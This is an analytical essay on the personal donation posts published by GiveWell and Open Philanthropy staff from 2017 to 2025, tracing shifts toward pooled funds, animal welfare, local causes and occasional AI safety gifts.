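In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2018*, eleven of the twelve writers planned to give to Malaria Consortium or to GiveWell for regranting, and GiveWell expected to send the regranted money to Malaria Consortium. The twelfth, Devin Jacob, gave mainly to GiveDirectly. Christian Smith had given 80 percent to a deworming charity in 2016, but in 2018 gave directly to Malaria Consortium because GiveWell might otherwise use the money for deworming.

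### Two posts after the separation

After GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated in 2017, most of the longtermists, who consider improving the far future a leading moral priority, wrote about their donations in Open Philanthropy's own post, which had nine entries.

Morgan Davis, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants, made the largest stated commitment. Davis gave 75 percent to the Long-Term Future Fund, 15 percent to the EA Community Fund and 5 percent each to funds for animal welfare and global development. Donors to these funds choose a cause, and a manager chooses the grants. Beckstead managed the first two, so he would direct 90 percent of Davis's donation.

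Davis had considered giving directly to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps researchers pay for things their universities are slow to approve, such as a web designer. Davis knew about this problem from work, but decided that giving directly would be like picking stocks when a mutual fund would probably do better. Beckstead knew more about that group and the alternatives. The small gifts for animal welfare and global development were a hedge in case Davis was wrong about the long-term future.

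Zabel had expected to give to farm animals and Raising for Effective Giving in 2015. She made no large donation in 2017 because she had front-loaded her giving in 2016, but she now expected most of her donations to go toward the far future. Beckstead gave to his personal donor-advised fund for purposes similar to those of the funds he managed. Toner gave most of her donations to a new project that friends were starting, and Cotra entered another lottery, intending to support the same project if she won. The project was not public and neither identified its cause, so support for it cannot be counted as giving for AI risk or the long-term future.

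Berger repeated his 2016 allocation of 80 percent to GiveWell's recommendations, 10 percent to farm animals and 5 percent each to GiveDirectly and GiveWell's costs. But he had changed his mind about population ethics, the study of how to value the number of people who will ever live and whether it is good to create more. He called his new view "somewhat unusual" without explaining it. That view and a paper on how bednets affect population growth made him about 50 percent more optimistic about bednets than the typical GiveWell employee.

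The change also made him more sympathetic to work on the far future and global catastrophes. He gave nothing to either at the time, but would consider doing so if he saw specific opportunities that were short of money. His allocation stayed the same even though his values had moved toward longtermism, so a list of recipients can be a poor guide to what donors believe.

Of the ten people in GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2017* (2017), only Rosenberg and James Snowden planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund. Each planned to give it 10 percent of their donations, with another 10 percent for animal welfare and 80 percent for global health. Both wanted to signal that they cared about these causes and to make themselves think more about them. Snowden didn't know enough to judge organizations working on the long-term future and was happy to leave the choice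 to Beckstead.

Christian Smith gave only to global health, but thought that reasonable people with other values could find animal welfare or the far future much more cost-effective. Smith also admitted that working at GiveWell might have influenced the choice, which entries rarely acknowledge. The two posts probably differed partly because of this influence and partly because people interested in the far future were more likely to work at Open Philanthropy.

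### Did long-term causes still need money?

GiveWell staff who gave nothing to long-term causes often argued that other donors had already funded them. Hassenfeld reasoned similarly in 2016, when he considered two biosecurity groups that he thought were extraordinary but was unsure what his money would add to Open Philanthropy's. In 2017 he talked to Beckstead about the long-term future and again decided that GiveWell's charities had more pressing needs.

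In GiveWell's 2018 post, Hassenfeld wrote that he had asked Karnofsky whether individuals with longtermist views had promising places to give. He came to believe that Open Philanthropy and others were covering most of the opportunities he would find most promising. Amar Radia also thought that organizations focused on the long-term future were not short of money, and gave 25 percent to animal welfare instead. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of animal welfare too, and Radia didn't explain in the post why those groups needed the money more.

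In Open Philanthropy's 2017 suggestions for donors, Beckstead wrote that bringing more money into AI safety seemed less important than it had a year earlier. Dewey still suggested the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, but could not say exactly what more donations would achieve after Open Philanthropy had granted it nearly $2 million. He gave his own long-term donations to the Long-Term Future Fund because he thought money did more good when someone with time and experience could give it in larger amounts.

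Donors outside these organizations were divided. Dickens reports in *Where Some People Donated in 2017* that Ben Kuhn put 80 percent of his donations in a donor-advised fund because most of his top candidates were not particularly short of cash. Zvi Mowshowitz gave to MIRI and called AI safety "the most important, urgent and under-funded cause."

Dewey wrote in Open Philanthropy's 2016 suggestions that about $1.5 million a year would have let MIRI grow as fast as it could. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 a year to reflect its strong reservations about MIRI's research. Beckstead understood that MIRI could not afford to try out at least two promising researchers. He favored larger grants than his colleagues did, and thought this difference was a large part of the reason such organizations had funding gaps.

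A donor therefore had reason to give more to MIRI if they agreed with Beckstead, but little reason if they trusted Open Philanthropy's overall judgment. Hassenfeld could not settle this by asking Karnofsky, because Karnofsky led the organization that had chosen to leave the funding gap. By 2017, though, Beckstead no longer thought MIRI needed money more than the Future of Humanity Institute did.

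Small, new projects were a better reason to keep giving. Telleen-Lawton gave $25,000 of his lottery winnings to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in 2017. He had met its leaders while teaching at workshops they organized near Prague. The money let the group hire its first employee. After talking to one of the leaders, Telleen-Lawton estimated that the hire would otherwise have taken at least eight more months. The group later helped organize a summer school and a research program on AI safety. He gave the remaining $23,500 to a pandemic forecasting project in 2020.

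In *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020), he concluded that there was more room than he had expected for longtermist donors giving tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. But this might apply only to people well placed to hear about projects early, as he was in the San Francisco Bay Area. He also took more than three years to give the money away. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* describes another winner, who had expected to fund the far future or the effective altruism community. This winner, however, found many large donors who already knew the main far-future organizations, and made the first grant to animal welfare instead.

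The Long-Term Future Fund's later record supports Telleen-Lawton's view. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its decision to close. They totaled just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each, which is about the size of his lottery prize. These grants suggest that Hassenfeld's argument was stronger for established organizations than for new ones, though they don't show how many good projects lacked money in 2018.

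Few GiveWell employees had the time or contacts to find new projects themselves. Rosenberg again set aside 10 percent for long-term causes in 2018, but had not chosen a recipient. He planned to enter the money in a donor lottery if he didn't find one after a little more research.

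## 2019 to 2026: the posts after the separation

A year later, Rosenberg had still not chosen a recipient for the 10 percent. He wrote in GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2019* (2019) that he would keep it in a donor-advised fund until he found a promising way to reduce global catastrophic risks. His was the only entry that year that allocated money to this cause, and no entry in the next three posts did.

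GiveWell published seven staff posts from 2019 to 2025, with 103 entries. As of early December 2026, it had not published that year's post. For each cause, the table counts the entries that include any donation to it, including gifts the writer still planned to make.

| Year | Entries | GiveWell or its funds | Other global health and poverty | Farm animals | Local, political or civic causes | AI and other catastrophic risks |
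|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2021 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 15 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 | 17 | 14 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 2024 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 2025 | 17 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 1 |

AI and other catastrophic risks appear in five of the 103 entries, and 84 include a gift to GiveWell or one of its funds. Some gifts, such as those to refugee charities, are hard to classify, so the counts for other global health work and for local causes could be off by one or two.

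Local, political and civic causes had the largest increase, from 4 of 15 entries in 2019 to 11 of 17 in 2025. Farm animal causes rose from two entries to seven. Turnover among the volunteers explains some of the growth in gifts for animals, but Hassenfeld, Arjmand and Crispin had all written entries for years before they added the cause.

### From named charities to pooled funds

In 2019, staff who supported top charities either chose one, usually Malaria Consortium, or gave to GiveWell for regranting. Nicole Zok saw little reason to choose a charity in December. GiveWell estimated that another dollar would do 17 times as much good at AMF as in cash transfers, and 16 times as much at Malaria Consortium, a difference too small to be meaningful. How soon each charity would spend the money mattered more, and GiveWell would know more about that in early 2020.

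Andrew Martin pointed to a recent change that a donor who had already picked a charity could not have made. GiveWell had sent $10.1 million from the last quarter of 2018 to Malaria Consortium, then decided that the next quarter's money would do more at AMF, whose needs had become more urgent.

Jim Bobowski agreed that regranting led to the best results, but his family voted for Malaria Consortium because saving a life for about $2,300 felt more tangible. Hollander had a stronger reason to choose a specific charity. She valued preventing deaths very highly, and GiveWell, which allocates pooled funds according to its values as well as its research, could have sent regranted money to a charity that mainly raises incomes.

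In 2020 GiveWell began calling its regranting option the Maximum Impact Fund. Fifteen of the sixteen writers in GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2020* (2020) gave to it. In 2022 GiveWell began to require high confidence in a top charity's impact as well as high expected impact. According to *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option*, grants to programs outside the top charities list were becoming a bigger part of GiveWell's work, so it added the All Grants Fund for donors who wanted to support them. It then renamed the Maximum Impact Fund the Top Charities Fund.

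The All Grants Fund can support top charities as well as newer organizations, research and more speculative projects. In the fund's first year, eleven of the fifteen writers in GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2022* (2022) chose it. Alex Singal, who advised donors, still preferred the Top Charities Fund. In GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2023* (2023), Singal accepted that the All Grants Fund would probably do more good in the long run, but took comfort in knowing that money given to the Top Charities Fund would soon pay for proven health programs.

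James Snowden made a case against the pooled funds in GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2021* (2021). As GiveWell raised more money, it put more of its research time into large opportunities. Snowden thought this was right for GiveWell, but that it could leave smaller and possibly more cost-effective projects unfunded. A donor well placed to find those projects might do more good by funding them than by giving to a pooled fund.

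Snowden was such a donor. He had led GiveWell's investigations of several small grantees, including the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention. But he did not want to mix personal donations with professional grantmaking, so he ruled out the groups he knew best and expected to give to the Maximum Impact Fund after all. GiveWell had also introduced a quicker process for small grants, which partly answered the objection.

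Pooling donations made the posts less informative about individual charities. In 2013, a reader could follow eleven people's reasoning about cash transfers and deworming. By 2020, many writers mainly expressed trust in GiveWell's researchers, who were their colleagues and sometimes included the writers themselves.

### Hassenfeld returns to GiveDirectly

Hassenfeld gave to GiveWell for regranting in 2019 and wrote, repeating a sentence from his previous two entries, that its research was the best it had ever produced. In 2020 he gave the vast majority of his donation to the Maximum Impact Fund, about 10 percent to a political campaign, and 5 percent to local people struggling during the pandemic. In 2021 he explained that he didn't look for other places to give because, when he found something that might be as cost-effective as the fund, he tried to change GiveWell so that it would evaluate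 and recommend it.

In 2022 he gave 80 percent to the All Grants Fund and 20 percent to GiveDirectly, which had received his whole donation in 2013. This time he accepted GiveWell's estimate that its funds did about ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly. By that estimate, his 20 percent did as much good as 2 percent given to the All Grants Fund, so he gave up about 18 percent of what his donation could have achieved.

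One of his reasons was gratitude. He often used GiveDirectly to explain global poverty, describing a Kenyan family who replaced their thatched roof and no longer had to sleep at a neighbor's house when it rained. GiveDirectly had also let him choose at random which households to visit, so he saw more than its success stories. His other reason was that cash relies on "fewer debatable judgment calls". He had based his whole donation on a similar argument in 2013, but this time he applied it to a fifth.

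Gratitude for a charity's past help is a poor guide to how much good the next dollar will do, though rewarding the charity's openness may encourage others to be open. Giving to GiveDirectly also became a smaller sacrifice. GiveWell's *Staff Members’ Personal Donations for Giving Season 2024* (2024) lists him as giving it 10 percent of his donation, after GiveWell had raised its estimate of the charity's cost-effectiveness. He now thought GiveWell's next grants would do two to three times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, so he was giving up 5 to 7 percent of the good his whole donation could do.

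His first substantial gift for farm animals came in 2023, when he gave 20 percent to the Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund and cut GiveDirectly's share to 5 percent. He had become convinced that factory farming causes enormous preventable suffering, and Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal program, suggested the fund. In 2024 and 2025 he gave 10 percent to the Humane League, an animal charity, and did not explain why the share was smaller.

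This was a bigger departure than the return to GiveDirectly. His 2021 approach could not cover animal charities because GiveWell does not evaluate them, and he did not suggest that it should. He also did not discuss what his money would add to Open Philanthropy's, the question that had stopped him from giving to biosecurity in 2016. None of his entries from 2019 on mentions the long-term future.

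### Giving to animals while working on poverty

Until 2021, Arjmand had given nothing to farm animal charities, partly because Open Philanthropy seemed to be funding the area sufficiently. But GiveWell's funding had grown so fast that it was no longer clear that good animal charities were better funded than good global health charities. Arjmand split the money about equally between the two causes and admitted there was no principled reason for that ratio.

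A year later Arjmand expected the animal gifts to largely replace money from Open Philanthropy or the Animal Welfare Fund, and was "fine with that" because both did great work. This is consistent, since a gift that frees a large donor's money for similar groups still helps animals. Replacing a large donor's money is a serious problem only when that donor would spend it on something the smaller donor values much less.

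In 2019, the family of Teryn Mattox, now GiveWell's director of research, gave half of its donations to GiveDirectly and half to help farm animals. The family planned to give the first half to malaria prevention the next year, but instead gave nearly everything to help animals in 2020 and has continued to do so. Mattox cites the number of animals on factory farms and the intensity of their suffering, and feels comfortable with the choice because Mattox's work at GiveWell already helps poor people.

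Working in a cause does not by itself make donations to that cause less useful. If an additional dollar does the most good in global health, that is true no matter who gives it. Mattox's split makes more sense for someone who is unsure how to compare people with animals and wants to help both, or whose skills suit one cause while money is scarcer in the other.

### Justice and local need

The pandemic and the protests over racial injustice in 2020 led several staff to give outside GiveWell's field. Whitney Shinkle, the director of operations, gave about 90 percent outside it and felt a particular obligation to people harmed by others, for example through war or political violence. Shinkle added that such violence cuts people off from basic health care. Snowden considered giving to racial justice groups the same year but decided against it. Snowden saw justice as mainly about inequality and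 thought the greatest source of inequality was where a person is born.

Michael Eddy argued in 2019 that the most effective ways to change unjust systems probably can't be measured with rigorous evidence, so GiveWell would tend to miss them. He regranted part of his donation through GiveWell and gave the rest to groups working on legal rights and government programs, relying mostly on contacts he trusted. If Eddy is right, good opportunities exist outside GiveWell's research, but his argument doesn't help donors without such contacts find them.

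Jeremy Rehwaldt's giving shifted from the All Grants Fund toward groups seeking systemic change. In 2022, Rehwaldt gave roughly a third each to the All Grants Fund, groups seeking systemic change, and work on climate change. By 2025, groups seeking systemic change received about 70 percent and the All Grants Fund 10 percent.

Maggie Lloydhauser gave about 20 percent locally in 2024 and the rest to the All Grants Fund. She lives in a rural town where about 40 percent of people are below the poverty line, and few neighbors can afford to support its food pantry and library. She wrote that she would give almost only to GiveWell if she lived in a wealthy area. But the places where GiveWell's grantees work have even fewer people with money to spare, so her reasoning supports choosing certain local causes over others better than it supports giving locally at all.

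### The 2025 aid cuts

In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency. Five of the seventeen writers in GiveWell's post that year mentioned the cuts. Kameron Smith stopped giving to political campaigns and to civil rights and climate groups, and gave only to the All Grants Fund, partly because of the new needs and partly for lack of time to research other options. Tori Shepard gave more to GiveWell and switched to the same fund. Lucy McNamara, a researcher who had worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also switched after seeing grants that would fill gaps USAID had left.

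The Top Charities Fund could not have paid for much of this work. According to GiveWell (2026), malaria prevention made up 53 percent of its grants in response to the cuts, but treatment for malaria, malnutrition and syphilis made up another 38 percent.

Two writers preferred to choose organizations themselves. Lisa McCandless, who had spent a career in global health, gave to a few affected groups whose leaders she trusted. Sarah Eustis-Guthrie supported several new charities, because young organizations find it harder to raise money. Hassenfeld did not mention the cuts, and his entry was nearly identical to the previous year's.

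Staff who write in December 2026 will be giving alongside far more money from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Reid acknowledges that each additional dollar will do less good because of the new commitments, but expects that GiveWell will still find many more cost-effective grants than it can fund.

### Who gives to AI safety

Dilhan Perera's 2023 gift was the first for catastrophic risks in GiveWell's posts since Rosenberg's. Perera and a partner gave 40 percent to the All Grants Fund, 40 percent to the Animal Welfare Fund and 20 percent to Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which supports work on AI and other catastrophic risks. They considered how much each problem mattered, how tractable it was and what they already contributed through their careers. They kept the same split in 2024.

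Calum Richards made a small gift in 2024 to METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Richards was mainly paying off student debt, but expected most future donations to go to AI safety. In 2025 Calum Best, a chief of staff at GiveWell, gave about 20 percent of personal donations to several groups working on AI research, policy and education, and about 80 percent to animal charities.

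Open Philanthropy's *Where Open Phil Staff are Making Personal Donations in 2024* (2024) has fifteen entries, and eight of the writers gave to GiveWell. Open Philanthropy employed specialists in AI risk, but only a few of the writers gave to anything related to AI, and none reported a percentage for it.

Five of the fifteen worked on catastrophic risks. Chris Webster, on the biosecurity team, gave to shrimp welfare, and Nisha Austin, on the same team, gave mainly to global health and poverty. Eli Rose gave to Wild Animal Initiative, made a few small gifts to people working on AI safety, and supported a political candidate whose views on AI and animals Rose considered sensible.

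Javier Prieto gave 10 percent of his income through GiveWell, choosing global health because his job already dealt with catastrophic risks. He also gave $5,000 to Lightcone, which runs online forums where people discuss AI safety. He had benefited from its work, and he thought Open Philanthropy might have kept funding it if Good Ventures had not left the area. This reverses the fungibility argument, because a small donor has more reason to give to a group when its large donor leaves for reasons the small donor doesn't share.

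Jake Mendel, who worked on technical AI safety, had previously given 10 percent of his income each year to AMF. He now suspected that donating to AI safety would do more good, for the same reasons he had chosen to work on it. He was wary of putting both his career and his money into one area, but thought the expected impact might justify it. He had not yet chosen a recipient. His entry is the only one in the post that directly questions the habit of giving outside one's own field. Because of that habit, donations are a poor measure of how worried Open Philanthropy's staff were about AI.

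Aaron Gertler gave to Tarbell, which supports journalists covering AI, and to several groups in other fields. Berger made a smaller gift to Horizon, probably the organization that places technology policy experts in the US government. He gave most of his charity budget to GiveWell, with a quarter of that gift going to its operating costs. GiveWell's operating costs are less than 10 percent of the money it moves, so he deliberately paid more than his share. GiveWell passes on any surplus as grants.

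Coefficient Giving's 2025 post has thirteen entries, and at least six of the writers gave to GiveWell. None of the thirteen argues for giving to AI safety, but none has a job title in that field. The organization's AI specialists evidently did think small donors could be useful, because four days earlier the technical AI safety team had recommended METR in the staff's published suggestions for individual donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The team thought donations would help METR hire, since it competes with AI companies for staff but takes no money from them.

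Such suggestions are a separate series from the posts about personal giving. Gertler (2019), in *Open Philanthropy Staff*, introduced that year's suggestions and noted that the organization had published suggestions in each of the previous four years. Open Philanthropy appears to have published no personal donation posts between 2018 and 2023. It presented its 2024 post as the start of an "annual tradition", although it had tried the format once before, in 2017.

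### Imitators and a critic

Other organizations have adopted the format. Giving What We Can (2025), which asks people to pledge 10 percent of their income, published its staff's donation choices and linked to those of GiveWell and Coefficient Giving staff. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, published *How Our Team Gives* (2025), and Animal Charity Evaluators has published a similar post.

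In February 2026 a reader named Arnold questioned whether publishing the posts was wise. He argued that people who read GiveWell's blog already trust it, so an entry they agree with changes little, while one that supports a cause they dislike could put them off. Rehwaldt replied that staff express their commitment to GiveWell mainly through some 2,000 hours of work a year, and that their donations don't reflect its decisions as an organization.

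The staff posts can do more for people who already agree with GiveWell than Arnold thought, though he may be right about the risk. Katie Skoff had planned since college to donate part of her income but found it harder than expected. In 2025, two years after graduating, she began giving 10 percent, and she credited the posts with helping to persuade her that it was manageable.
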